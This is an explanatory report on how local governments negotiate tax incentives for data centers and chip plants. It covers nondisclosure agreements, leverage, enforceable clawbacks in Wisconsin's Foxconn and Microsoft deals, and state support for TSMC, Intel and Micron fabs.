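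Companies hide their names as well as their terms, as Meta did in Richland Parish. In Georgia, a water authority released a data center agreement with the company's name blacked out, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026). Council members who don't know which company they are dealing with can't look up what it accepted in another state or whether it already owns land nearby.

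Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, traces these nondisclosure agreements to Amazon's search for a second headquarters in 2018, when the company made every competing city and state sign one. He argues that offers reached billions of dollars because no government knew what the others were doing. Several cities offered Amazon more than the places it chose, so the bidders probably underestimated how much the company cared about things other than the subsidy.

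Officials and companies give several reasons for confidentiality:

- Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's development agency, says that companies don't want rival states to see each other's offers. She also says that the agreements let her bring more officials into the talks early.
- Wes Cummins, chief executive of the data center developer Applied Digital, cites securities law. A new campus can be inside information at a publicly traded company, and an agreement protects officials who might break insider trading rules without knowing it.
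- Developers want to protect the names of possible tenants, their financing and their engineering plans, a consultant told Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*.

These are reasons to keep some facts private for a while, but not to hide the tax terms until the vote. The securities problem ends when the company announces the project, and engineering drawings can stay secret while the size of an abatement is public. Keeping rival offers secret helps the company much more than it helps the governments making the offers.

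West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, won a $10 billion data center without nondisclosure agreements, which its president, Kenny Havard, declined to use. The parish posted the signed deal, the land appraisals, and the water and power agreements on its website. Residents still have concerns about the project, but they can see what the parish gave. This case contradicts Bourgeois's claim that without nondisclosure agreements "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen", but it doesn't prove that every company would accept such openness.

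Some of the largest companies have since said they will give up the practice. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments. Amazon followed in October, days after the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee asked four companies about agreements that conceal incentives and zoning exemptions (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar pledge in November, and Google has said it will end or phase out the agreements.

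Saxena points out that the pledges don't always cover a company's partners or contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. A law is harder to get around than a pledge. Robinson reports that California has banned the practice, Pennsylvania's governor has barred agencies he oversees from signing such agreements for data centers, and Washington State's governor has proposed a ban covering state and local agencies. Elsewhere, a council can adopt a rule requiring any agreement to list the specific trade secrets it protects and to expire, say, 60 days before a vote.

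### Short deadlines and development boards

Companies are in a hurry because delay costs them revenue. Amazon also argues that the country has to build quickly because other countries want the benefits of AI too, according to WSOC-TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026). Officials worry that the project will go to whichever place answers first. In December 2025, Louisiana's utility regulators adopted a "lightning speed" rule for approving power plants that serve data centers and other industrial projects.

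A fast decision is therefore worth money to the company, and a county can ask for something in return. If Ash County can issue permits three months sooner than Birch, a site like Walczak's gains almost as much in revenue as the sales tax exemption saves it in the first year. A county that gives the company both the tax break and a quick vote gets nothing in return for either, and it loses the time it needs to check the company's figures.

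Applied Digital wanted to build a $3.6 billion campus near Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people in Rapides Parish, Louisiana. A state-created development board negotiated the deal, and the parish's elected government had no control over the decision. Every board member signed a nondisclosure agreement, some of them in January 2026. The board approved the deal on April 23 at a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced it in May, and residents questioned the company at a town hall in June, too late to change the terms. Company representatives said an environmental study had found negligible effects, but they would not release it.

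The board's director, Ralph Hennessy, said that the company required the agreements and that economic development depends on them. Development boards have staff who know how to negotiate these deals, a skill most council members lack. But a board whose purpose is to attract companies has little reason to turn one away, and voters can't remove its members directly. Where state law allows, a council can let the board negotiate and keep the final vote on any abatement above a set amount.

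### State laws that leave a county little to trade

Most states grant the sales tax exemption almost automatically, so a company keeps it even if it refuses every local request for a noise limit or a water cap. The county can withhold only its own, smaller tax break.

Texas counties have little authority to regulate data centers, so they use tax breaks and development agreements to get developers to accept conditions, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants to repeal the state tax exemption. At least 28 counties have asked the legislature for more authority. Without it, a county has to give up property tax revenue to get protections that a county with zoning powers could require.

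West Virginia went further in 2025, when its legislature barred counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise and land use rules to large data centers that the state certifies. The law also leaves the host county only 30 percent of the property tax from such a site. Supporters wanted to attract the industry by sparing developers a separate fight in each county. In Tucker County, for example, a company has proposed a gas-fired power plant for a data center. If the state certifies the site, local officials will have no zoning vote to trade for quieter fans or a greater distance from houses.

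Bourgeois argues that a community that doesn't want data centers should zone against them before one arrives. She is right about data centers at least, since every county now knows they exist, although critics object that nobody can write rules for every industry that might come. A county can classify data centers as a use that needs case-by-case approval, which lets it approve them with conditions, but only where the state has not taken that power away.

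### Settling taxes before power and water

Commissioners in Richland Parish approved Meta's local tax breaks 13 months before state regulators voted on the gas plants for the site. By the time residents learned that the plants could outlast Meta's power contract, the parish could no longer use its tax vote to press for a longer contract.

A company has a fair reason to ask for tax terms early, because it can't compare two sites without them. The parish could have met that need by approving a tax break that would take effect only after the company signed a power contract and a water agreement with stated minimum terms. The Dalles, by contrast, settled its water and tax agreements with Google within a day of each other.

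### Why some places have more leverage now

Communities may have more bargaining power than they did five years ago. AI companies are competing for a small number of very large sites with good power connections, and residents are blocking more of the alternatives. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* that this has given communities "at least a sliver of their own leverage". They think officials still tend to accept the first offer, or negotiate only minor terms, because they fear missing out.

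The November 2026 elections probably strengthened that position. Voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*), and Saxena counts at least 14 Ohio municipalities that passed bans or restrictions. Each ban removes a site from the market and makes a willing town with electric power more valuable. Two days after the vote, OpenAI promised financial guarantees against canceled projects and said it would publish a "local compact" of the terms for each site. A council can ask for that compact before it votes and copy the promises into its own agreement.

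### What communities have obtained

State regulators have imposed most minimum payments, through power tariffs like those in Ohio and Virginia. A county can ask for the same protection in a tax agreement. If a company forecasts $4 million a year in property tax, the county could set a floor of $3 million, so that the company, not the schools, covers any shortfall below that amount from a low assessment or a late server replacement.

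Direct gifts are usually small compared with the project. Amazon is investing $10 billion in Montgomery County, Missouri, and the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Amazon Investing $10 Billion in Montgomery County* lists $3 million for emergency dispatch and more than $1 million for a building at the county fairgrounds, together about 0.04 percent of the investment. If equipment makes up 77.5 percent of the cost, as on Walczak's site, and the state exempts all of it, Missouri's 4.225 percent sales tax on the first set of equipment would have been about $327 million, roughly 80 times the value of the gifts. Officials should compare a gift with the tax break rather than with what the county had before.

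Training and research programs may last longer. Microsoft, which is building a large AI campus in southeastern Wisconsin, is working with Gateway Technical College to train more than 1,000 students over five years for data center jobs. It also helped open a laboratory in Milwaukee where manufacturers learn to use AI. Goetzel and colleagues present Wisconsin as a model but acknowledge that nobody negotiated these programs as part of a single deal. Microsoft's president comes from Wisconsin, and the company has been active there for more than a decade, so other states can't count on the same result.

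A New Jersey law offers AI companies up to $250 million in tradeable tax credits in return for investments of similar size in the state's universities, startups or business incubators. The state still pays for the credits, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if the company would not have made those investments anyway.

### What happened to places that refused

A local government can refuse one term without rejecting the whole project. West Feliciana kept its data center after refusing secrecy. When Tucson rejected a project entirely, the developer continued outside the city with a design that needs far less water.

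A place that loses a proposed data center gives up few permanent jobs, judging by the Brookings comparison with canceled projects. The lost tax revenue ranges from almost nothing, where the county would have waived most of the tax, to a large share of a small county's budget.

A statewide moratorium on data centers can hurt one town the most. In 2026 Maine's legislature passed the first such moratorium, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have ended a $550 million plan to convert a closed paper mill in Jay. She signed a separate law barring state tax incentives for data centers, so a developer can still build in Jay, but without those incentives.

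### Why a poor rural county may have little leverage

Scarce electricity gives leverage to whoever controls it, usually a utility and the state commission that regulates it. The county controls land use approval and the local tax. If a transmission line crosses ten counties with similar farmland, the company can replace any one of them with another. If Birch also valued the project at $60 million in the bidding example, Ash would have to pay the full $60 million to win and would gain nothing.

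Slattery and Zidar found that poor places tend to pay more per job, yet companies usually accept deals from counties that are richer and more urban than average. Slattery later found that the places struggling most rarely make the short list. An official in such a county may reasonably fear that no other company will come, and the company's negotiators will know this.

The project may also be worth less to a rural county, because Yue and Zeng found negligible job and wage gains outside metropolitan areas. Most of its value there is therefore the tax revenue, which the company asks the county to waive. Ash County's $60 million might consist of $55 million in tax revenue and $5 million in other benefits. A $50 million abatement would then leave the county with $10 million and little reason to want the data center.

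A small county can make up for its lack of expert advice at little cost. In the Texas program, each company paid a large application fee that covered the school district's own consultants, so even the smallest district could hire people who had negotiated dozens of similar deals. A county can charge data center applicants the same kind of fee. The consultants should work for a fixed sum, as they did in Texas, because an adviser who earns a percentage only when a deal closes has a reason to close it.

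## Writing clawbacks that can be enforced

Even with good terms, a government needs a remedy if the company doesn't meet them. It can withhold the subsidy until the company delivers, or pay early and rely on a clawback, a contract term that makes the company repay or lose the subsidy. Withholding is usually safer because the government doesn't have to sue to get its money back.

### Paying before or after results

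Suppose Ash County offers a company $20 million to create 200 jobs, and there is a 30 percent chance that the company never creates them. The county's contract is with a subsidiary that may own little except a building already mortgaged to lenders, so the county might recover only a quarter of the money. If it pays first, it has a 30 percent chance of losing $15 million, a risk it avoids by paying only after the jobs exist.

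Companies reasonably want the money early because they spend most of theirs during construction. At an interest rate of 8 percent, $20 million today is worth as much to the company as $29.4 million in five years. A county that can invest at 4 percent would have to set aside $24.2 million now to make that later payment. With the 30 percent chance of failure, paying later costs the county $16.9 million on average, and paying first costs $18.5 million. If a solvent parent company guaranteed full repayment, paying first would cost about $14 million. Without that guarantee, paying later is cheaper whenever the chance of failure is above about 22 percent.

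A property tax abatement works partly like payment after results, since the company saves tax only on what it has built, while a sales tax exemption works more like payment in advance. On Walczak's $1 billion site, about a quarter of the 20-year saving comes in the first year, before many of the permanent staff have started. A state could instead collect the tax and refund it after an accountant confirms the jobs and investment. The company would lose the use of the money for a year or two, but the state would not have to recover it from a subsidiary.

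### Foxconn's contract with Wisconsin

In 2017 Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, promised to build a $10 billion display screen factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and employ 13,000 people. In return, the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), the state's development agency, offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits. The credits were refundable, so the state would pay the company any amount above its tax bill in cash.

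Foxconn had to earn the credits each year. According to a contract summary by WEDC (2017), the company would receive credits worth 17 percent of eligible wages and 15 percent of its investment. It needed 520 eligible jobs at the end of 2019 to receive any job credits for that year, and 2,080 to receive the full amount.

Foxconn then reduced its plans. It reported 688 employees for 2019, but WEDC counted only 281 eligible jobs, according to the Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2020). WEDC also concluded that Foxconn had not started building the factory described in the contract. It awarded no credits, and Foxconn had received none for earlier years. Foxconn's lawyer argued that the company had more than 520 full-time workers and had invested $750 million, while the state counted about $300 million in investment, WUWM (2020) reported.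 Because WEDC had not paid anything, Foxconn had to prove that it qualified for credits, and the state did not have to prove that it was owed a refund.

The two sides signed a smaller contract in April 2021 and expanded it in November 2025. The table shows the most Foxconn could earn under each version.

| Contract | Maximum credits | Jobs | Investment | Maximum credit per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
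| 2017 | $2.85 billion | 13,000 | $9 billion | $219,000 |
| 2021 | $80 million | 1,454 | $672 million | $55,000 |
| 2025 | $96 million | 2,616 | $1.2 billion | $37,000 |

The Office of Gov. Tony Evers' *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion* overstates the benefit of the 2021 contract. The $2.77 billion is the difference between the maximum credits under the old and new contracts, and Foxconn was no longer on course to earn the old maximum. Wisconsin had paid nothing under the old contract. Under the new one, Foxconn had qualified for $62.9 million by the end of 2024, according to WEDC (2025), or about $51,000 for each of its 1,242 jobs. Paying for results protected the state from the cost of a factory that Foxconn never built, but no contract term returned the money the state had spent on highways for the project.

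### What the village had already spent

Mount Pleasant had to spend money before it saw results, because Foxconn needed land, roads and sewers before it could build. In November 2017 the village created a tax incremental district, an area where the tax on new development goes first to repay the cost of preparing the land. That includes tax that schools and the county would otherwise receive. Wisconsin Public Radio described it as a $911 million district.

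The village spent just over $152 million on 132 properties and another $7.9 million on relocating people, according to records that WPR obtained. Dozens of homeowners received relocation orders. By the end of 2018, the village and Racine County owed $350 million, according to figures in the *Annual Tax Incremental District Report* (2025) by Ehlers, the village's financial adviser. That is about 16 times what the village now raises from property tax in a year. In 2020 the district collected only $0.7 million in tax. McGregor (2022) reported in *‘We’re stuck with this white elephant’* that the state backed 40 percent of the local borrowing.

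The village and county did get security from Foxconn. According to Racine County, the company paid $60 million in advance for land, agreed to special assessments of about $7.3 million a year, and gave the local governments a mortgage on its property. An affiliate initially guaranteed up to $135 million more. Foxconn also promised that its campus would be worth at least $1.4 billion for tax purposes from 2023 to 2047. If the value falls short, the company pays the missing tax regardless of what it has built.

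Foxconn's payment for 2026 shows how this works. Ehlers puts the campus's taxable value $410 million above its pre-development level, which brings in $6.4 million at the projected tax rate of $15.62 per $1,000. At $1.4 billion, it would bring in $21.9 million, so Foxconn owes the remaining $15.5 million. The company had already paid $14.3 million and $15 million for the two previous years, according to *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025* (Conquest-Ware, 2026).

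The guarantee has protected the village so far. Together with the special assessments, it provides about $28 million a year, compared with scheduled debt payments of about $15 million a year from 2027. But much of Foxconn's money is closer to a loan than a penalty. Foxconn got back its $60 million advance in 2023. Ehlers projects that the district will also return all $44.8 million of the make-up payments by 2038, and all $91.9 million of the special assessments, without interest. The district must hold three years of debt payments in reserve before it makes these repayments.

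### Microsoft on Foxconn's land

In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy 315 acres in the district for slightly more than $50 million. Foxconn had to release its rights to the site, and the proceeds went to Foxconn as partial repayment of its advance, Racine County reported. Microsoft later agreed to buy about 1,000 more acres, and the local governments kept the right to buy that land back if the company did not build by agreed dates, according to RCEDC (2023), the county's development corporation. Microsoft also guaranteed another $1.4 billion of taxable value by 2028.

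In return, Microsoft could recover up to $5 million a year of its property tax, about 18 percent of the tax Ehlers expects from the areas Microsoft is developing. The payments depended on new taxable value, so the village would owe nothing if Microsoft did not build.

The first data center opened in June 2026. The Village of Mount Pleasant's *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive* reports that more than 550 people work on the campus. A second data center is due in 2028, and the village board has approved up to 15, according to *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026). Ehlers expects the district to pay off its debts and close in 2039, eight years before its deadline, even without counting the second data center.

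Microsoft's buildings will also end Foxconn's make-up payments, which stop when the combined value of the main areas reaches $2 billion. Ehlers expects this to happen in time for Foxconn to owe nothing from 2027, even though Foxconn's own campus will still be worth far less than $1.4 billion. Mount Pleasant's finances are recovering mainly because a second company wanted the land. The prepared land was probably only part of the reason Microsoft came, since it also plans a data center on about 240 acres in Kenosha, 8 miles away. Another village that buys farmland for one company can't count on a second company wanting it.

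### The clauses and the failures they prevent

A contract has to define which jobs count. Wisconsin's wage rules for Foxconn were clear. Each worker had to earn at least $30,000, and the average had to be $53,875. The rules on where people worked were weaker. The Legislative Audit Bureau found that WEDC's procedures could credit Foxconn with all the wages of certain employees who had worked in Wisconsin for as little as five days in a year. They also excluded residents of more distant states, even if they worked at the site.

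An accounting firm checked 93 people on Foxconn's list and found that 25 had used their badges to enter the company's buildings on fewer than five days in 2019. Two others said they worked for a different firm. The contract also counted jobs on December 31, which would let a company hire in December and dismiss people in January. Using an average of monthly payrolls prevents that.

For a data center's job target, the main questions are whether contractors and transferred employees count. About half of a typical center's workers are contractors, so a target of 50 jobs could require 50 employees, or only 25 if contractors count. Since 2016, Virginia has let companies that invest at least $500 million count employees they move from another data center in the state, JLARC reported. Such a company can therefore meet its target without adding a job in Virginia.

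Officials should measure investment by taxable value, because companies and governments count spending differently. For 2019, Foxconn claimed $750 million in investment, WEDC counted about $300 million, and only $202 million might have qualified for credits. Microsoft's first data center in Mount Pleasant is a $3.3 billion investment, but Ehlers estimates that the whole area will have a taxable value of about $1.7 billion once it is complete. Wisconsin does not tax servers as property, which probably explains most of the gap. Estimates can also fall after approval. Casey (2026) reports in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* that in October 2026 the village's planners cut the expected value per acre of Microsoft's expansion from about $10 million to $7.7 million.

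A minimum tax payment has to apply even if the company wins a valuation appeal. Suppose a county taxes a $400 million data center at $15.62 per $1,000 and collects $6.2 million a year. If the owner appeals and a court cuts the value to $250 million, the tax falls to $3.9 million. With a $6 million minimum, the owner still pays $6 million, provided the contract states that the minimum applies regardless of appeals or the age of the equipment.

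The minimum tax payment should be set in dollars, not as a property value. Foxconn guaranteed a property value, so the tax revenue from that guarantee shrinks when the tax rate falls. At the 2020 rate of $20.64 per $1,000, a $1.4 billion campus would have brought in $28.9 million a year, $7 million more than in 2026.

An outside accountant should check the company's figures, and anything the accountant can't confirm should not count. When Wisconsin awarded the first credits under the 2021 contract, WEDC excluded all the wages of 69 employees because the accountants could not verify how much of their work took place outside the state, according to the Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2022). The company pays the accountant, so the government should approve the accountant's method in advance. WEDC failed to do that in 2019 and corrected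 it the next year.

A parent company's guarantee makes a clawback worth pursuing. Foxconn subsidiaries signed Wisconsin's contract, so Foxconn's parent, Hon Hai Precision, guaranteed 75 percent of any repayment, and its chairman, Terry Gou, personally guaranteed the rest. A buyer may be much weaker financially than the original company, so the guarantee should continue after a sale until the buyer's parent has signed an equivalent one. The same rule should apply when a company sells its buildings and leases them back, as Meta did in Louisiana.

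Even a guaranteed clawback can be too small. Foxconn could have earned about $1.05 billion in credits by the end of 2022. If it had then cut its workforce below the 2023 minimum, the state could have reclaimed at most $500 million. Missing the job targets in the first five years did not trigger repayment. A simpler rule would require full repayment in the early years and reduce the amount the longer the company keeps its promises.

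The contract should also name the events that trigger a remedy. Under Wisconsin's 2017 contract, Foxconn would have been in default if it had stopped operating for 12 months or moved the work elsewhere. A data center can stand half empty without closing, so its contract needs another test, such as minimum electricity use. If a project is delayed, the best remedy is often to take back the land, as Mount Pleasant arranged with Microsoft. The village could not do this as easily with Foxconn, which held rights to land it had not used.

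Changes to the contract should require the same public vote as the original. In 2017, state board members had to approve the Foxconn deal based on a staff review, without seeing the contract, according to Urban Milwaukee's *WEDC Shifts on Foxconn Contract*. The 2021 change was more open, with a published comparison of the old and new terms. A total ban on renegotiation would have been a mistake, because it would have tied the state to a contract for a factory that nobody was building.

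Officials also need to compare each amendment with the previous promise. In 2025 WEDC announced 1,374 new Foxconn jobs on top of the 1,242 that existed at the end of 2024. But the 2021 contract had set a target of 1,454, so Foxconn had already promised 212 of the new jobs, and the amendment only gave it a later deadline for them.

### Why data center clawbacks rarely apply

Virginia's exemption includes a clawback. A company can buy equipment tax-free before it meets the state's conditions, but it must pay the tax if it hasn't met them by a set date, generally within three years. It must invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs. According to JLARC, the jobs must pay at least 1.5 times the local average wage, and areas of high unemployment require only 25 jobs.

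Companies can easily meet these targets. In fiscal year 2025 alone, the 62 companies in the program invested $48.6 billion, according to the *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report*. That is an average of $783 million each, five times the minimum. Once a company meets the conditions, its exemption grows with its purchases while the required number of jobs stays the same.

Raising the job target would not solve this. If Virginia kept its ratio of 50 jobs per $150 million invested, a $5 billion data center would need almost 1,700 workers, far more than such a site employs. In 2019, JLARC recommended that the state lower or remove the job requirement in struggling areas, because the exemption had brought them little growth. A data center's main benefit is tax revenue, so a minimum local tax payment that rises with the exempt purchases would be a better condition than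 a job target.

Capping the tax break in dollars in the original approval would also help, because a larger building would not then automatically bring a larger tax break. LeRoy and Tarczynska found in 2025 that no state limited how much a single data center could save. Michigan designed its local abatements for manufacturers with many workers (Gardner, 2026, *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*). In Saline Township, Michigan, the developer of a data center called The Barn raised its estimate of the project's value ninefold and asked for an abatement worth $147 million. The township approved one about a ninth that size (Gardner, 2026, *Massive data center wins local tax break*).

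In another reduction, Microsoft voluntarily gave up its $5 million a year in Mount Pleasant in September 2026, after promising in January not to seek local property tax cuts. The village now gets $4.9 million of that each year, and the county's development corporation gets $100,000. The village plans to use its share to hold down property taxes and buy equipment without borrowing. A clawback could not have produced this money, because Microsoft had exceeded its targets.

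Neither case tests whether officials will reclaim money from a company that has failed to meet its commitments, because Saline Township acted before it granted the tax break and Microsoft acted voluntarily. A demand for repayment publicizes a bad deal and may lead the company to cut more jobs, so officials have reasons to avoid making one. Slattery and Zidar found that large subsidized firms created, on average, roughly as many jobs as they promised. This suggests that complete failures like Foxconn's first plan are not typical, but many firms could still have missed their targets.

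A council can ask its state agency how many companies have missed their targets, how many received extensions and how much they repaid, though the records may be incomplete. Virginia's law requires a report on companies' purchases, savings and jobs, but does not specifically require a count of missed targets or repayments. The report also can't disclose an individual company's tax savings. LeRoy and Tarczynska recommend publishing annual figures for each site and the name of its ultimate owner, and penalizing companies that don't report. Without this information, residents can't tell whether a company owes them money.

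## Judging a deal for a chip plant

A deal for a chip plant is more like Wisconsin's contract with Foxconn than a data center exemption. The company promises thousands of permanent jobs, the local government has to build roads and sewers before production starts, and the plant takes years to open. The federal government also pays, usually far more than the state does.

### What a fab brings that a data center does not

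A chip plant, or fab, etches circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and AMD, expects the first three fabs on its Phoenix campus to employ 6,000 people. Micron, the only American maker of memory chips, promises 9,000 jobs at four fabs in Clay, near Syracuse, New York.

These workforces are large, but small relative to the investment. TSMC's three fabs have a budget of $65 billion, or almost $11 million per job. Walczak's model data center costs $20 million per job, and Volkswagen's plant in Chattanooga cost about $500,000 per job. A fab therefore creates roughly twice as many permanent jobs per dollar as a data center, and about a twentieth as many as a car plant.

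Fabs also need specialized suppliers, some of which move nearby. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* counts more than 70 semiconductor expansions in Arizona since 2020. Phoenix has begun to protect land that suppliers might use. In May 2026 the city amended its agreement with the developers of the area around TSMC's campus, according to ABC15's *Phoenix restricts data center growth at 2,300-acre development*.

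Water is a bigger part of the bill than roads. When Phoenix agreed in 2020 to spend $205 million on infrastructure for TSMC, $107 million was for wastewater and $37 million for water supply, according to Taiwan News. TSMC plans to recycle at least 90 percent of its water, but the recycling plant isn't due until 2028, more than three years after the first fab started production. Nearby Scottsdale got a firmer commitment from ASM, a chip equipment maker, which had to secure 600 acre-feet of renewable water (about 195 million gallons) and transfer it to the city, according to the City of Scottsdale's *City Council Report* (2026).

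A single data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, but TSMC broke ground on a chip plant in April 2021 and didn't start volume production until around the end of 2024. Over three or four years, chip prices can collapse or the company can run short of cash, so delay is a normal risk of these deals.

### Federal money and the contest between states

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022 to reduce American dependence on foreign chips. The act provided $52.7 billion in direct funding, including $39 billion to help companies build and equip plants. The Commerce Department negotiates each award and pays it in stages. Micron, for example, receives money as it completes construction, production and commercial milestones, according to NIST's *Micron (New York)*.

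The Act also created a tax credit for companies that build or equip chip plants. Congress set it at 25 percent of the cost and raised it to 35 percent in 2025, so a company that spends $10 billion on qualifying buildings and machines now gets $3.5 billion back. Companies do not have to meet a job target to receive the credit.

State and local support is small compared with federal support. An early entry in Good Jobs First's *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry* lists $235 million in state and local support for TSMC's first two fabs, while the company thought federal support could reach $15 billion. The federal money mainly offsets the higher cost of making chips in the United States. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, warned in 2023 that costs in Arizona were at least 50 percent higher than in Taiwan, according to *Chips in the Desert* (2026), a Stanford case study.

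The tax credit is worth the same in every state, so it helps bring a fab to the United States without favoring Arizona over Ohio. But the Act keeps states competing over the location, because a company can't get a grant unless a state or local government has offered it an incentive. The law sets no minimum incentive and no limit on the bidding.

It is hard to tell whether states now offer more because of the Act. Phoenix and Ohio made their deals before it passed, and New York made its deal with Micron soon after. New York's offer is the largest of the three, but the state also had to compete with places that had bigger chip industries. In Slattery's model, a state with a disadvantage has to pay more with or without federal money.

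A company can also move federal support from one state to another. The White House's *President Biden Announces Up to $6.1 Billion Preliminary Agreement with Micron* (2024) described a plan for Micron to build two fabs in Clay, New York, and one in Boise, Idaho. The award now covers two in each place. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that Micron was speeding up the Idaho fabs and shifting federal money to them, and Construction Kenya put the amount at about $1.2 billion. Officials in New York should not count a federal award as money committed to their county.

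### What happened to jobs around Phoenix

Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, is the best place to see how large chip plants affect local employment. TSMC is building there and Intel is expanding, and together they have committed about $300 billion through the 2030s. In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, Pinghui Wu and Annie Liu of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston estimated the effect on jobs through the end of 2025.

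They used synthetic difference-in-differences, a variant of the synthetic control method in Bahar and Wright's draft:

1. For each industry, they chose up to 40 counties with about as many jobs in it as Maricopa had before the pandemic. They left out Maricopa's neighbors and counties with chip projects above $10 billion.
2. They weighted those counties so that their average rose and fell with Maricopa's employment from 2015 to early 2021. The average had to follow the same path but did not have to match the number of jobs.
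3. They gave more weight to the earlier quarters that best predicted later employment.
4. They compared growth after TSMC broke ground with growth in the weighted average.

Suppose an industry in Maricopa grew from 10,000 jobs to 15,000 while the weighted average grew 13 percent. Without the fabs, the industry would have had about 11,300 jobs, so the estimated effect is 3,700 jobs, or 33 percent. Wu and Liu found the same percentage for companies that put up nonresidential buildings.

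| Industry | Average effect, 2021–2025 | Effect in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 9,700 more jobs | 14,900 more jobs |
| Suppliers | 7,100 more jobs | 11,600 more jobs |
| Semiconductor manufacturing | No measurable change | About 1,300 fewer, well within the margin of error |

The construction and supplier jobs totaled 26,500 in 2025. More than 80 percent of the supplier jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services, such as equipment sales and engineering. Few were in factories, because specialized suppliers move production only when local demand is large enough to cover the cost. Until then they ship from elsewhere, and Arizona's imports of chemicals, metal products and machinery from Taiwan rose relative to other states'.

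TSMC had more than 3,000 workers in Arizona by early 2025, but Intel was cutting staff there at the same time, so the missing semiconductor jobs do not mean that TSMC failed to hire. Semiconductor employment was also falling in the comparison counties, and Wu and Liu can't tell whether the new American capacity contributed to that decline. A county without an existing chip maker would have no cuts like Intel's to offset new hiring, so its net gain in manufacturing jobs could be larger.

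The construction estimates are the strongest, partly because TSMC and Intel were clearly the largest builders. The supplier total is less certain because only one of the eight supplier industries, machinery wholesalers, passed every statistical test. The fabs also went up during the recovery from the pandemic, which could have favored Phoenix for other reasons. Wu and Liu checked remote work and population growth and found that neither explained the gains.

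Restaurants, shops and other local services also grew 3 to 8 percent more than in the comparison counties, and consumer and house prices rose 4 to 5 percentage points more. Wu and Liu treat these results as suggestive because the pandemic hit the same industries.

### Whether the gains will last

Construction accounted for more than half of the jobs gained in 2025, and those jobs end when building stops. Some supplier jobs will end too, because engineers and metalworkers also depend on construction. Maricopa's building boom should last longer than most because the companies had spent less than a quarter of their commitments by the end of 2025. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by another $100 billion, to $265 billion.

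Manufacturing jobs should grow as more fabs open, and more suppliers may then build factories nearby. But Wu and Liu expect the number of jobs to stay low relative to the money spent. Nationally, chip makers invest about $100,000 a year per employee, compared with $16,000 across all manufacturing.

One estimate puts the federal government's cost per job at about $550,000 in grants, or close to $1 million with tax credits, compared with $22,000 to $125,000 in studies of economic stimulus. The grant total includes all $7.86 billion awarded to Intel, although Fortune's *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025* (2025) reported that at least $1.5 billion of it was for Ohio. Without that money, the grants come to about $490,000 per job. The awards also pay for fabs that have not opened, so the cost per job should fall once they do, but many of the jobs counted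 are temporary.

Counties with smaller projects will probably gain much less. Wu and Liu cite a study by Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026), which estimated average gains of 110 to 180 semiconductor jobs and 140 to 200 nonresidential construction jobs in each county that the Act affected. Wu and Liu also estimated construction gains at five other sites, and only the gain in Williamson County, Texas, was clearly different from zero. Their estimate for Intel's Ohio project may miss much of the effect because they used data from Franklin County, and the fabs are in neighboring Licking County.

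### Three deals compared

Ohio and New York have offered far more per promised job than Arizona, not counting Arizona's property tax cut. The table leaves out federal money.

| | TSMC, Phoenix, Arizona | Intel, New Albany, Ohio | Micron, Clay, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and local support | At least $305 million, plus a 70% property tax cut | About $2 billion; up to $2.7 billion with all infrastructure | Up to $5.5 billion from the state; $2 billion more in local proposals |
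| Promised permanent jobs | 1,900 in 2020; 6,000 for three fabs | 3,000 | 9,000 over 20 years |
| Support per promised job | At least $51,000, plus the property tax cut | $667,000 to $897,000 | $611,000 to $838,000 |
| First production, original plan | 2024 | 2025 | 2028 |
| First production, current | Started around the end of 2024 | 2030 or 2031 | 2030 |
| Jobs to date | More than 3,500 | Early hires, training in other states | Construction only |
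| What the public can do about delay | Withhold tax credits until an accountant confirms the jobs | Reclaim a $600 million grant if Intel misses a 2028 deadline | Withhold state credits until Micron invests and hires |

### TSMC in Arizona

The $305 million consists of Phoenix's $205 million of infrastructure, three $30 million state tax credits and a $10 million state grant. According to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Qualified Facility Tax Credit Program*, a company that invests at least $2 billion can get $30,000 for each new full-time job, up to $30 million a year. If Arizona paid that for all 6,000 jobs, total support would reach $395 million, or about $66,000 per job.

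The property tax cut could be worth more than everything else. TSMC gets it because its campus is in a foreign trade zone, a federally designated area with special customs rules. If the campus would otherwise owe, for example, $50 million a year, the cut would save TSMC $35 million a year, and the total savings would pass the $305 million within nine years. A council comparing its own offer with Arizona's needs to get the amount the campus would otherwise owe from the county assessor.

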